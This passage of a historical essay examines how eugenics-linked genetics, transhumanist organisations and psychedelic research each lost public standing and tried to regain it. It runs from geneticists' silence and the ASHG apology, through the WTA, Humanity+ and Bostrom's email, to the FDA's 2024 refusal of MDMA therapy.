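That last reason looks much weaker given what followed, because the laws remained available to officials who wanted to use them more. Officials had carried out fewer than 20,000 of these operations by January 1935, about half of them in California. The American Society of Human Genetics puts the total for the twentieth century at about 70,000. So roughly 50,000 took place after that date, when several leading geneticists had already condemned the movement.

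Earlier protests by geneticists might have stopped some of the state sterilisation laws. Bleecker Van Wagenen, a campaigner for sterilisation, admitted that the laws had usually been passed through the efforts of a few enthusiasts with influence in a legislature. A respected geneticist could have challenged such a group's scientific claims at a state hearing without facing the public demand that helped the immigration bill through Congress.

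There are also reasons to think protest would have achieved little. The House committee heard Jennings and ignored him. Paul found considerable evidence that supporters of sterilisation mostly did not care whether feeblemindedness was hereditary. They thought institutions cost too much and that the people in them would be bad parents. Several Scandinavian countries, Germany and Japan adopted compulsory sterilisation between 1933 and 1940, even though geneticists had known the main scientific objections for years. Geneticists' silence probably did the most harm before the mid-1920s, when campaigners still depended on the prestige of genetics and states were passing many of their laws.

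The historians also disagree about how far science caused eugenics to decline. Kevles thinks advances in genetics did much to turn the reformers against the mainline movement. Paul objects that the crucial discoveries dated from before 1920 and that eugenicists had made many of them. She gives more weight to revulsion at Nazi crimes and to the campaigns for civil rights, patients' rights and women's rights from the 1960s. She admits that her evidence comes mainly from a few famous geneticists, and that a discovery may take decades to change people's minds. Both could be partly right, because science may have changed the reformers' minds without changing the laws.

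Silence protected some parts of genetics better than others. Geneticists who worked on fruit flies and maize kept their standing, but the study of human heredity almost came to a halt in the United States in the 1930s. When James Neel gave up fruit flies to study people, many of his friends thought it "a very rash move". Eugenics was not the only reason. The field had few jobs, and people are hard to study because they live long and choose their own partners. But the association with eugenics did put people off. One physician refused to help a new institute for human genetics in Minnesota until he saw that it was not promoting eugenics.

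This resembles the damage that Azoulay and colleagues found in fields close to a fraudulent paper, but human geneticists had been much more involved in eugenics than the innocent researchers in those fields had been in the fraud. Eugenicists had dominated research on human heredity, so some of the distrust was justified.

### New names and an apology

Journals and societies dropped the word "eugenics" over several decades. The *Journal of Heredity* removed it from its subtitle in the 1930s, around the time it stopped publishing biased studies of people. Penrose wanted to rename the *Annals of Eugenics* when he became its editor in 1946. Fisher objected that this would be like taking away a ship's flag, and the journal became the *Annals of Human Genetics* only in 1954. The American Eugenics Society kept its name until 1972, when it became the Society for the Study of Social Biology.

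Outsiders learn little from a new name unless the people or the work change too. The people did change in Minnesota, where the eugenics society had dissolved by 1930. Its successor, the Minnesota Human Genetics League, began in 1945 with 47 charter members, none of whom had belonged to the old society.

The American Society of Human Genetics separated itself from eugenics much less clearly. Its founders set it up in 1948 to restore the field's credibility, and Muller was its first president. But nine of its presidents also served as directors or presidents of the American Eugenics Society, three of them while they led the genetics society. One of the nine, Claude Nash Herndon, performed compulsory sterilisations for the state of North Carolina.

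The society also remained reluctant to speak in public. In the 1960s William Shockley, a physicist, claimed that Black people inherited lower intelligence. The society's leaders decided not to issue a statement, partly because they doubted that members would agree on one. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen made a similar argument, and the society's social issues committee would not rebut it because it "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". The committee asked members to write their own articles instead.

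Critics outside the society were less cautious. Allen credits the population geneticist Richard Lewontin, the psychologist Leon Kamin and others with showing the public in the early 1970s how controversial Jensen's work was among scientists. He thinks this is why Jensen's theory lasted only about a decade, although *The Bell Curve* revived it in 1994. In 1999 the society issued a statement opposing any coercive effort to restrict reproduction on genetic grounds.

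The society began to investigate its past after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020 and the protests that followed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism*. Its January 2023 report names the presidents who supported sterilisation and describes what Herndon did. The investigators did not find that the society as an organisation had directly helped the eugenics movement, but they also found no record that it had taken a strong stand to keep out people who promoted eugenic ideas.

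The society apologised the same day for its early leaders' part in eugenics and for failing to consistently oppose harmful uses of genetics (American Society of Human Genetics' *ASHG Documents and Apologizes for Past Harms of Human Genetics Research*). It promised to oppose such uses and to decide on further steps after consulting its community.

In *The American Society of Human Genetics Struggles to Face Its Past*, Resta and Paul (2023) found much to admire in the society's willingness to acknowledge its links to eugenics. Robert Resta, a retired genetic counsellor, had published a three-part series on those links about three years earlier, and the society's report cites some of it.

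## How transhumanists built a more respectable organisation

Geneticists mostly renamed their existing societies and journals. In 1998, transhumanists who disliked their movement's reputation founded a new association instead, though they kept most of the movement's ideas and many of its people.

In the association's FAQ, Bostrom (2003) wrote that transhumanists want wide access to technologies that end ageing and extend human abilities. He also counted studying the dangers of those technologies as part of transhumanism.

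### The Extropians

Max O'Connor, a British graduate student in California, renamed himself Max More to show that he meant to keep improving. In 1988 he and another student, T. O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy*, named for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992.

*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) gives a detailed account of the group and its rivals. James Hughes, a sociologist, was also secretary of the new association and a left-wing critic of the Extropians, so he was not neutral in these disputes.

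More's early principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that free markets should organise society instead of governments. Many Extropians also expected a "Singularity", a sudden break in history caused by artificial intelligence or another new technology. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the institute's board, thought the Singularity's effects on society hardly mattered, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

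Remarks like this were easy to attack. In a 1996 online debate, Paulina Borsook, who wrote for *Wired*, accused More of selfishness, elitism and escapism. The email list also drove away people who shared its members' hopes. Hughes describes vicious attacks on dissenters and says women left because of the "adolescent, hyper-masculine" arguing. In an early 2002 poll, more than 80% of Extropians were men, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

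### A new association

Bostrom (1998), then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, told fellow transhumanists in *Announcement* that the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) aimed at "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline". He founded the WTA with David Pearce, a British utilitarian who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. Bostrom later wrote in *A history of transhumanist thought* that the WTA also aimed to make room for transhumanists of every political view and to free the movement from the "cultishness" that some critics saw in its earlier gatherings.

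The founders wrote a short Transhumanist Declaration and the much longer FAQ. More than 50 people commented on drafts of the FAQ, and More himself contributed to it. The new documents differed from the Extropians' early positions in several ways:

| Subject | Extropians in the 1990s | WTA documents, 1998–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Markets should replace it | No party line; the FAQ suggests progressive taxes if technology widens inequality |
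| Dangers of technology | Usually dismissed as fixable or worth the risk | The Declaration warns of extinction; the FAQ calls a risk estimate below 20% "unduly optimistic" |
| Whose interests count | Mainly the individual's own | Those of every being that can feel, including animals and future machines |
| Main forum | An email list | A journal, annual conferences and email lists |

The *Journal of Transhumanism* gave academics somewhere to publish, and was later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which left the movement's name out of the title. Attention from prominent opponents is better evidence that outsiders respected the movement's work than its own journal could be. In 2004 the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, who sat on President Bush's Council on Bioethics, called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. He thought it threatened the equal rights on which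 democracy depends, a more serious charge than calling its supporters cranks. The WTA may deserve only part of the credit, since advances in cloning and genetics had already made human enhancement a public issue.

The association kept its ties with the Extropians. The Extropy Institute gave it a tense reception but later became an affiliate. In early 2002, Hughes assured readers of *WTA Officers and Membership* that Extropians were well represented "at all levels of decision-making". He also wanted a strong moderator to remove abusive posters from the association's email list. In *WTA NEWS September 22, 2002* (2002), the association welcomed its honorary vice chairs, who included More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More.

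Max More, the Extropians' leader, had also changed his views. In 2000 he replaced the principle of "spontaneous order" with "open society" and accepted the rule of law, although most people on his email list remained libertarians. The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) therefore gave moderates a name and documents of their own without making anyone choose between the two groups. But critics of the Extropians could still find More among the WTA's honorary officers.

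### Neo-Nazis in the webring

Some people drawn to transhumanism were more embarrassing than the libertarians. In 1999 Lyle Burkhead, a transhumanist from the Extropians' circle, wrote that Nazi Germany was "the only model we have" of a transhumanist state. Hughes found no sign that Burkhead promoted the idea further.

A website run by someone calling himself Marcus Eugenicus caused more trouble. It belonged to the Transhuman webring, a circle of websites that linked to one another, and in 2000 Hughes revealed that it was full of neo-Nazi propaganda. Eugenicus wanted a separate nation that would breed and engineer a superior species, by state coercion if necessary. Its citizens would owe their first loyalty to the state, which would not spend money on curing diseases it could breed out. He called racial purity an invalid concept because the new species would keep changing, but he also linked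 intelligence to race.

Most people in the webring's discussion group hated his Nazism, though a few enjoyed his attacks on "political correctness". They argued over whether a neo-Nazi could be a transhumanist and whether the webring should remove his site. Some feared a public relations disaster, while others thought that anyone who claimed to be a transhumanist had a right to be heard. The webring's owner refused to remove the site and closed the webring instead.

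Two new webrings replaced the one that had closed. One banned racist sites and had 17 members by 2002. Eugenicus started the other, for sites that were "pro Transhumanism and anti PC", and took some of the old members with him. The owner of the original webring had avoided a ruling on free speech by closing it, but its members then had to choose a side, which made it easier for outsiders to tell the two camps apart.

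On 25 February 2002 the WTA adopted two resolutions. In the first, it declared doctrines of racial supremacy "incompatible with the fundamental tolerance and humanist roots of transhumanism" and said that organisations advocating them were not welcome as affiliates. In the second, it classed neo-Nazi eugenics, Eugenicus and his group, UFO cults and the Raëlians (a religious movement that believes aliens created humans) as "not transhumanist".

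These resolutions served more to condemn than to expel. Hughes names no one who lost their membership because of them, and about 1,500 people had become "basic members" simply by signing up. The first resolution applied to organisations, so a racist who belonged to none could presumably have remained a member.

It is also doubtful that a vote can make someone "not transhumanist". Hughes wrote that the movement's core ideas "can be mated with any secular ideology". If so, a Nazi can be a transhumanist in the plain sense of wanting to use technology to surpass human limits. The association relied on its Declaration, which supports the well-being of all sentient beings, and its FAQ, which had already called racism unacceptable. Anyone who accepted these documents had to reject Eugenicus. The association drew its boundary where it was useful, as the Victorian physicist Tyndall did when he described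 science, but it had published the principles behind that boundary before the scandal.

### The Raëlians' clone

Events ten months later seemed to justify the second resolution. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid, a company associated with the Raëlians, announced the birth of the first cloned human, a girl it called Eve. *Experts Are Suspicious of Claim of Cloned Human's Birth* (Kolata, 2002) reported the next day that specialists strongly doubted the claim. Michael Guillen, the journalist who was supposed to verify it, soon gave up for lack of cooperation and could not rule out "an elaborate hoax", according to an editor's note to *Deja Vu All Over Again, Raelian Clone Claim Recalls a 1978 Hoax* (Weiss, 2003).

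The WTA seems to have made no statement about Clonaid, but its chair, Bostrom, published an essay dated the day of the announcement. *Human Reproductive Cloning from the Perspective of the Future* (Bostrom, 2002) asked readers to imagine being a clone and hearing politicians and moralists treat their existence as a crime. Bostrom accepted that safety might be a reason to delay cloning, and argued that a clone would have as much dignity as anyone else. He did not mention the Raëlians or Eve. The essay reworked his earlier *What I think about human cloning* (Bostrom, 2001), so he may have had it nearly ready when the news broke.

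Bostrom said nothing about the Raëlians, which kept the argument on cloning itself, where he had a position to defend. But it also meant that readers who knew of transhumanism only from the news would not have learned that the WTA had rejected the group.

A clear rejection might not have helped much. In the Washington Post article *A Threat to Our Coherent Human Future* (2003), the environmental writer Bill McKibben used the Raëlians to attack scientists who despised them. Robert Lanza of the biotechnology company Advanced Cell Technology had called the announcement "appalling". McKibben answered that Lanza had predicted genetic improvements to embryos' intelligence and muscles, and that the company's head, Michael West, hoped for physical immortality. McKibben wrote that Rael, the group's leader, might be "a kook", but that his vision was too much like "a spreading idea of a post-human world".

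This is guilt by association in part, because Raël's white jumpsuit has no bearing on Lanza's research. But McKibben also quoted what Lanza and West wanted and explained why he opposed it. That argument didn't depend on the Raëlians, though they gave him a news story to attach it to. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against such uses of genetics, put the article on its website. *CGS Advocates for transhuman*, another list of the movement's advocates, names the chief scientist of the biotechnology company Geron among the mainstream scientists who had taken part in Extropian events. Respectable speakers can improve a fringe group's standing, but their participation also gives the group's critics a reason to name them.

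### Parents' choice and eugenics

The WTA could exclude neo-Nazis, but it could not easily escape comparison with eugenics, because many transhumanists want parents to be able to choose their children's genes. In the FAQ, Bostrom rejected the compulsory sterilisation of the early twentieth century and the assumptions about race and class behind it. He also thought selective breeding was far too slow to be useful, much as geneticists had concluded about rare recessive traits. But he defended parents' right to use genetic medicine or embryo screening to improve their chances of having a healthy, happy and talented child.

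Some critics think this keeps the part of eugenics that matters most. *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* (2023) describes transhumanism as a eugenic worldview inseparable from racism and prejudice against disabled people. On this view, the 2002 resolutions did not address the real problem, which is judging some kinds of people better to bring into the world than others. Critics also object that transhumanists usually compare themselves with the Nazis, which makes the difference look large. The British and American reformers who rejected compulsion are a closer match. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, published an essay called "Transhumanism" in 1957. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have since extended this lineage to present-day AI research.

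Transhumanists reply that individual choice differs from state coercion, a difference that mattered enormously to the victims of eugenics. Under Bostrom's principles, a couple who refused an embryo test would face no penalty. Parents would also want different things, so no official would decide what a good human being is. Bostrom also expected inherited changes to matter little, because they would take at least 40 or 50 years to have much effect, and by then adults would probably have faster ways to enhance themselves.

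But choice does not answer every criticism. Bostrom wrote that parents arguably have a moral duty to use safe and effective methods, even if the law should not normally enforce it. He also defended public subsidies that would lead to fewer disabled children, and acknowledged that some disability activists would call these eugenic. Prejudice can also influence parents' choices without compulsion. In India and China, many parents used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters, though both governments prohibited this, and far more boys than girls were born as a result.

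That example shows that free choices can add up to a discriminatory result, but not that governments should make the choices instead, as the eugenicists wanted. So the appeal to choice is a good defence against the charge of coercion but a weak one against the charge of ranking lives. To avoid the second charge, transhumanists would have to give up the claim that some traits are worth selecting, which most of them believe.

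### Humanity+ and Jeffrey Epstein

The WTA had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries within a few years of its reorganisation in 2001. In 2009 it changed its name to Humanity+ and aimed its message at a wider public, according to *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+* (2010), an article about the group's relations with the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Bostrom and Hughes chose to leave the board early the next year. The article also suggests that although the association was founded to make room for different views, affiliates such as the Mormons complicated its new image because many transhumanists think poorly of religion.

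Humanity+ also damaged its image by accepting money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that a foundation he set up had given the association $20,000 in 2011. The foundation had also given $100,000 towards the salary of Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was vice chairman of Humanity+, according to Goertzel's résumé. Scientists and others told the newspaper that Epstein had talked of having many women bear his children at his ranch in New Mexico. There was no evidence that he had done so, but the newspaper presented the plan as part of his interest in transhumanism, which it noted critics compare to eugenics.

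A donor's crimes have no bearing on whether people should try to live longer. Epstein also gave much larger sums to well-known universities, so his gift to the association is poor evidence that transhumanism had a special appeal for criminals. It is better evidence about how the association was run, because Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to charges that included procuring a minor for prostitution, and anyone who looked him up in 2011 would have learned of it. The 2002 resolutions dealt with racist doctrines and unwelcome affiliates, not with donors.

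### Bostrom's email and the closing of his institute

The most damaging disclosure for the respectability project concerned its founder, Bostrom. In 1996, two years before the WTA existed, he was a 23-year-old student and a regular on the Extropians' email list, where he wrote that Black people were "more stupid than whites", added that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur. *Transhumanism is Eugenics for Educated White Liberals* quotes the Vice report that publicised this in January 2023. Bostrom had been discussing how bluntly people should state offensive opinions, and had used the slur to show how listeners would hear such a sentence. This context explains why he wrote about the subject but does not excuse the claim, which he stated as his own belief.

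Bostrom published the email with an apology on 9 January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, then or now. But he left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups, and critics called the apology evasive. Because he spoke only when he expected exposure, he could hope for little of the credit that people may earn by reporting their own errors.

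Critics took the email as confirmation that racism had been present in transhumanism from the start. Together with Burkhead's post and the sympathy some showed Eugenicus, it does suggest that people in the 1990s scene tolerated racist talk, or at least met it fairly often. But all three incidents come from one small, overlapping network, so they are weaker evidence about the thousands who joined later, and they have no bearing on whether ageing can be cured. Humanity+'s later statement, *Transhumanists Condemn Police Brutality*, supports equal rights for people of every race, as the FAQ had done two decades before the email surfaced.

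By 2023 Bostrom was better known for the Future of Humanity Institute than for the WTA. He had founded the institute at Oxford in 2005, and it studied threats to human survival, including advanced AI. The university condemned the views in the email and opened an investigation. According to Bostrom, the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

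Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, 15 months after the scandal. By the institute's own account, it had been in a long dispute with the Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020, more than two years before the email became public. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The email may have made the institute harder to defend by then, but neither the institute nor the university publicly gave it as a reason for the closure.

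## How psychedelic research lost its standing and rebuilt it

Historians who have gone through the trial reports and the researchers' papers give Timothy Leary a smaller part in the collapse of psychedelic research than popular histories do, which often blame him for it. Leary became notorious in the 1960s, and by the late 1970s hardly anyone was still giving LSD or psilocybin to patients. Someone who knew only the order of events might similarly blame Bostrom's email for the closing of his institute.

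### Leary at Harvard

Timothy Leary was a lecturer in clinical psychology when he ate psilocybin mushrooms in Mexico in August 1960. That autumn he and Richard Alpert, an assistant professor, started the Harvard Psilocybin Project with pills from Sandoz, the Swiss company whose chemist had discovered LSD. Leary and Alpert gave the drug to students, writers, clergymen and prisoners, and often took it with them because they thought a subject needed friendly company more than a detached observer.

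Leary reported that prisoners in Concord, Massachusetts, who had taken psilocybin went back to prison much less often than others. Rick Doblin, a campaigner for psychedelic therapy, checked the records for a follow-up published in 1998 and found no such benefit. Leary had compared his own prisoners about 10 months after their release with other men 30 months after theirs, so the other men had had more time to reoffend.

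On Good Friday 1962 Walter Pahnke, a physician and one of Leary's doctoral students, gave psilocybin to ten theology students before a chapel service. Ten others got nicotinic acid, a vitamin that makes the skin flush. Most of the psilocybin group described mystical experiences, but everyone could soon tell who had taken psilocybin. Doblin traced the participants about 25 years later and learned that the researchers had injected one with a tranquilliser because he was so distressed, an incident Pahnke had left out of his thesis.

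Colleagues voiced their objections at a staff meeting in March 1962. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, complained that the project was anti-intellectual and valued having the experience over analysing it. Others worried about medical risks and about pressure on graduate students to take part. The *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, reported the meeting the next day. State officials then ruled that a physician must be present whenever the project gave anyone psilocybin.

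Harvard removed Leary and Alpert for misconduct, not for studying psychedelics. In May 1963, less than two months before Leary's contract ended, it stopped his pay on the grounds that he had left Cambridge without permission and was not teaching his classes. The same month Harvard's president, Nathan Pusey, dismissed Alpert for giving psilocybin to an undergraduate, which Alpert had promised not to do. Harvard could easily prove these charges without judging the science, but this left Kelman's more serious complaint, that the project was not really research, without an official answer.

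Leary then turned from research to promotion. He and Alpert ran a psychedelic centre in a Mexican hotel until the government expelled them that June, then moved to an estate at Millbrook, New York. In 1966 he founded a religion with LSD as its sacrament and was soon urging young people to "turn on, tune in, drop out".

### Whether Leary ended the research

In October 1962, before Harvard dismissed anyone, Congress amended the drug laws after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Until then, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new drug was safe. Now it also had to prove that the drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies.

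A controlled trial compares patients who get a drug with similar patients who don't, ideally without anyone knowing who is in which group. This method suits a pill that works whatever the patient thinks about it. But psychiatrists who used LSD thought it helped only as part of psychotherapy, with careful preparation and a trusted therapist. In *Efficacy and Enlightenment* (2014), Matthew Oram examined the trials that followed the 1962 law. He argued that researchers concentrated on trial design at the expense of the therapy, and that their difficulty proving that it worked did as much to end LSD psychotherapy as the controversy over recreational use.

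Researchers in Toronto gave LSD to ten alcoholics, a stimulant to ten and neither drug to another ten, and found no advantage for LSD. But they had strapped the patients to their beds and offered little comfort. Humphry Osmond and Abram Hoffer, who had reported great success with alcoholics in Saskatchewan, replied that the trial had removed what made the treatment work. They might have been right, but they had run no adequate controlled trials of their own to prove it.

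In *Flashback* (2005), Erika Dyck, a historian of the Saskatchewan work, gave two reasons for its failure. Medicine came to demand randomised controlled trials, which Osmond and Hoffer had not carried out, and governments banned LSD once people associated it with student riots and the counterculture. Leary is much more relevant to the second reason than the first. Even there he was not essential, since Canada restricted LSD, alongside thalidomide, in the winter of 1962–63, when he was still at Harvard.

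The dates help to separate his influence from other causes. The last column is a rough judgement.

| Date | Event | Leary's likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Sidney Cohen, a Los Angeles psychiatrist who had earlier found LSD fairly safe, warns of careless therapists and a black market | Little |
| October 1962 | Congress requires proof that new drugs work | None |
| 1963 | Sandoz limits LSD to researchers with government backing | Little |
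| April 1966 | Sandoz stops supplying LSD for research and gives its stock to the US government | Some, through bad publicity |
| 1966–1968 | California, Nevada and then Congress ban possession of LSD | Considerable |
| 1970 | Congress puts LSD and psilocybin in Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs | Some |

Research remained legal under all of these measures. The federal government kept funding some of it, and a team at Spring Grove, a state hospital near Baltimore, treated patients with psychedelics into the mid-1970s.

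Methodological problems alone do not explain why research then nearly stopped for about 15 years. Psychotherapists could not blind their patients either, yet research on psychotherapy continued. The early results were also better than they looked at the time. Krebs and Johansen (2012) pooled six randomised trials of LSD for alcoholism, with 536 patients, including the Toronto trial. At the first follow-up, 59% of those who had taken a full dose of LSD had improved, compared with 38% of the others, though the benefit had faded by 12 months. Most of the trials had been too small to detect such a difference alone. Researchers in another field might have combined the results and run a larger trial, but psychedelic researchers needed special licences, had no company to supply or sponsor the drug, and risked their reputations.

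Leary probably prolonged the gap in research, because he helped turn a disputed treatment into a symbol of revolt. But he was not to blame for the researchers' lack of convincing trials to show officials who asked whether LSD was worth the trouble.

### Returning by stricter method

American officials began to approve new human studies of psychedelics around 1990, when Rick Strassman of the University of New Mexico got permission to study DMT, a short-acting psychedelic. The study that did most to restore the field's respectability came out in 2006 and was led by Roland Griffiths of Johns Hopkins University, who was already known for his research on caffeine and sedatives.

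Griffiths and three colleagues screened 135 people and enrolled 36 healthy adults who had never taken a psychedelic. Each had an eight-hour session with a high dose of psilocybin and another with methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, which lasts about as long. The sessions were two months apart, in random order for most volunteers. Six people had an extra session so that volunteers and staff could not work out from the first session what the second would be.

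Of the 36 participants, 22 met the researchers' criteria for a "complete" mystical experience on psilocybin, compared with 4 on methylphenidate. Two months later, 67% rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. But 11 had felt strong or extreme fear during it, even though staff had prepared them for hours and sat with them throughout.

The journal *Psychopharmacology* published the paper with commentaries by four well-known scientists, including Charles Schuster, a former director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, and Herbert Kleber, a former White House drug official. Kleber thought the work valuable but feared that news of it would encourage young people to experiment. The field had lost its standing partly because of its own supporters, so approval from former drug officials was more valuable to it than praise from enthusiasts.

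Griffiths also distinguished himself from Leary, telling the public that his team was doing rigorous, closely supervised research, which Leary had abandoned. This is what Gieryn calls boundary work, and it described the difference in method fairly. The interests behind the study had changed much less. Griffiths measured mystical experience partly with a questionnaire that went back to Pahnke's Good Friday experiment, and one coauthor, William Richards, had worked with Pahnke at Spring Grove. Another coauthor, Robert Jesse, ran the Council on Spiritual Practices, which helped pay for the study.

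In 2008 the Hopkins researchers published safety guidelines that other teams adopted. They advised excluding anyone with a personal or close family history of psychosis, preparing volunteers over several meetings, and keeping two trained people in the room. Strict screening protects volunteers but makes results harder to apply to ordinary patients. The volunteers in the 2006 study were healthy, mostly well educated and already interested in religion, so their answers provided little evidence about whether psilocybin could treat depression.

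### MAPS, Lykos and the charge of a cult

Whereas Griffiths had tried to keep promotion out of sight, Doblin's Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS) both campaigned for psychedelics and used donors' money to run the trials needed to get MDMA approved as a medicine. MDMA, also known as ecstasy, produces feelings of warmth and trust rather than visions. MAPS began in 1986 in response to the US ban on the drug the year before (MAPS, 2026). In 2014 it founded a company to run the trials, according to Scientific American's *FDA’s Rejection of MDMA Psychotherapy for Trauma Draws Criticism from Psychedelic Experts*. The company later took the name Lykos Therapeutics.

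Across the two final-stage (Phase 3) trials, about 200 people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had therapy with either MDMA or a placebo. At the end of the second trial, 71% of the MDMA group no longer met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 48% of the placebo group.

By then MAPS had admitted to serious misconduct in an earlier trial in British Columbia. Videos from 2015 show two therapists, a married couple, lying beside a distressed participant, Meaghan Buisson, and holding her down. One of the therapists had sexual contact with her after the drug sessions, while she was still enrolled in the trial.

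An FDA advisory panel met on 4 June 2024 to consider Lykos's application for MDMA therapy. *How an activist group helped torpedo MDMA therapy*, a New York Times article by Andrew Jacobs and Rachel Nuwer, reports that about two dozen scientists, doctors and trauma survivors praised the treatment. Critics then accused Lykos of being "a therapy cult", of widespread abuse in its trials, and of hiding harmful effects. One critic, Neşe Devenot, said the worst harms were "not caused by MDMA, but by the people who were entrusted" with supervising it. Devenot sits on the board of Psymposia, a small nonprofit that publishes criticism of the psychedelic industry and that the Times called "a leftist activist group".

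The cult charge drew on MAPS's rhetoric as well as on what happened to Buisson. Chacruna's *Will MDMA win FDA Approval?* reports that critics saw the trial therapists as evangelists, and that journalists and activists had singled out Doblin's talk of "world peace" and "net-zero trauma". Griffiths and his colleague David Yaden had warned in 2022 that a bubble of hype around psychedelics would burst. Supporters of Lykos saw guilt by association, and some told Psychedelic Alpha's *Psychedelic Bulletin 167* that critics deliberately conflated MAPS with Lykos to attack MAPS's mysticism and Lykos's commercial motives. That defence is weak, because MAPS had created Lykos, paid for the research and written the therapy manual.

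The panel voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show MDMA to be effective for PTSD, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. In August the FDA refused approval.

### Failures of evidence and taint

Psychedelic Alpha's *One Year After FDA's MDMA Rejection* (2025) describes three rival explanations of the refusal: Psymposia got the application rejected, big drug companies did, or Lykos mishandled it. The FDA's records mostly support the last.

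According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), many members who voted no on effectiveness pointed to *functional unblinding*, in which people can tell from a drug's effects whether they have taken it, as the theology students could in 1962. People who know they received MDMA may improve because they are hopeful, while those who know they didn't may be disappointed. The two members who voted yes shared this concern but thought the measured effect was too large to dismiss.

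Published figures from the second Phase 3 trial of MDMA for PTSD allow a rough check on how much of the result expectation could explain. In that trial, 94% of people on MDMA and 75% of those on placebo correctly guessed which they had taken. Suppose that believing they had taken MDMA rather than placebo lowered people's symptom scores by *b* points, whichever they had taken. About 94% of the MDMA group and 25% of the placebo group held that belief, so the groups would differ by 0.94*b* − 0.25*b*, or 0.69*b*, even if the drug did nothing. The observed difference was 8.9 points. To explain all of it, belief would have to lower scores by about 13 points, nearly as much as the placebo group's whole improvement of 14.8 points, which included the effect of therapy. Expectation therefore probably doesn't explain the entire result, but it could explain a good part. Some people may also have guessed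 from how much better they felt, which would make the guesses weaker evidence of bias.

The FDA (2025) later published its refusal letter, which gives three grounds. The first is missing safety data. Lykos had trained its trial staff not to record "positive or favorable effects" as adverse events, although the trial's protocol defined the term to include them and the FDA had advised recording them. Regulators need to know about euphoria because it is a sign that people may abuse a drug. According to Psychedelic Alpha's *FDA Publishes Lykos Therapeutics’ MDMA Complete Response Letter (CRL)*, inspectors also found unreported adverse events from at least two sites.

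The FDA's second objection was that nobody knew how long the benefit lasted beyond eight weeks after the final dose. Lykos had a longer follow-up study, but it consisted of one visit, six months to two years later. Only some participants came, and many had tried other treatments in the meantime.

The third concern was participants' prior use of MDMA. About 40% had taken it before, compared with 16% to 21% of Americans with moderate or severe mental illness. Experienced users may expect more from the drug and recognise it more easily. According to the magazine Reason, Lykos replied that the FDA had known about prior use in earlier trials and had not objected, and that participants who had used MDMA before did as well as those who hadn't. This is a reasonable reply to the concern about experienced users, but it doesn't solve the problem of blinding, because first-time users can also notice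 the drug's effects.

All three grounds would have applied to a company with no connection to Doblin, Psymposia or Buisson. The misconduct is harder to classify. Citeline's *Lykos’ MDMA Trial Conduct Allegations Influence US FDA Advisory Committee* reports that the allegations affected the panel even though the FDA had told its members that the agency could not control therapists' misconduct. But the panel was judging a drug that makes people more suggestible and that they take during hours alone with therapists, so abuse by a therapist is a risk of the treatment as patients would receive it. The panel's proposed remedies, such as licensed therapists and training by an outside body, had nothing to do with punishing MAPS.

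The critics also changed what the FDA asked for. Its letter recommended that an independent party audit the trial records, including session recordings, and cited the critics' comments along with the agency's own doubts about the safety data. An audit would test the accusations that Lykos had abused participants and hidden harms. Critics who used the word "cult" gave an auditor nothing more to check, and they encouraged people to judge the data by Doblin's hopes for world peace.

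Soon after the refusal, *Psychopharmacology*, the journal that had published the Hopkins study, retracted three papers on earlier MDMA trials. Its editors cited protocol violations amounting to unethical conduct at one site. Gorsline, in *Resilient Pharmaceuticals Refiles FDA Application for MDMA-Assisted PTSD treatment*, adds that the authors admitted they knew of the violations and had neither told the journal nor removed the site's data. The papers did not report the Phase 3 results, so the retractions did not show that those results were wrong. But they gave readers a reason to doubt that the same organisation would disclose other problems, and that reason is closer to evidence than to guilt by association.

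Some specialists still thought the FDA had been too strict. Franklin King, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told Gorsline that the evidence in 2024 supported approval. Betty Aldworth, a director of MAPS, argued that the system for judging drugs was not designed for drugs given as part of therapy. Osmond and Hoffer had made a similar complaint in the 1960s. To address this, the FDA suggested a trial in which some patients take MDMA without psychotherapy, so that researchers could measure how much the drug and the therapy each contribute.

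### MDMA and psilocybin in late 2026

Lykos could not easily pay for another large trial. In May 2025 the British investor Christopher Hohn and Antonio Gracias, an associate of Elon Musk, took control. The company then received a $50 million refinancing, new executives and a new name, Resilient Pharmaceuticals, according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Psychedelic Bulletin 207*. MAPS now says it has no active role in the company's drug development. When Resilient reapplied in August 2026, its main evidence had not changed. It had run no new Phase 3 trial, and Gorsline reports that it relied instead on a new safety study of 32 people and on outside data, including a modest study with long-term follow-up by the Department of Veterans Affairs. Doblin continued to defend the original data but conceded that positive effects "had not been gathered at that time".

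| Developer | Drug and condition | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient | MDMA for PTSD | Reapplied in August |
| Usona Institute, a nonprofit | Psilocybin for major depression | Completed its application by 2 November |
| Compass Pathways | Psilocybin for depression that other treatments have not helped | Completed its application on 9 November |
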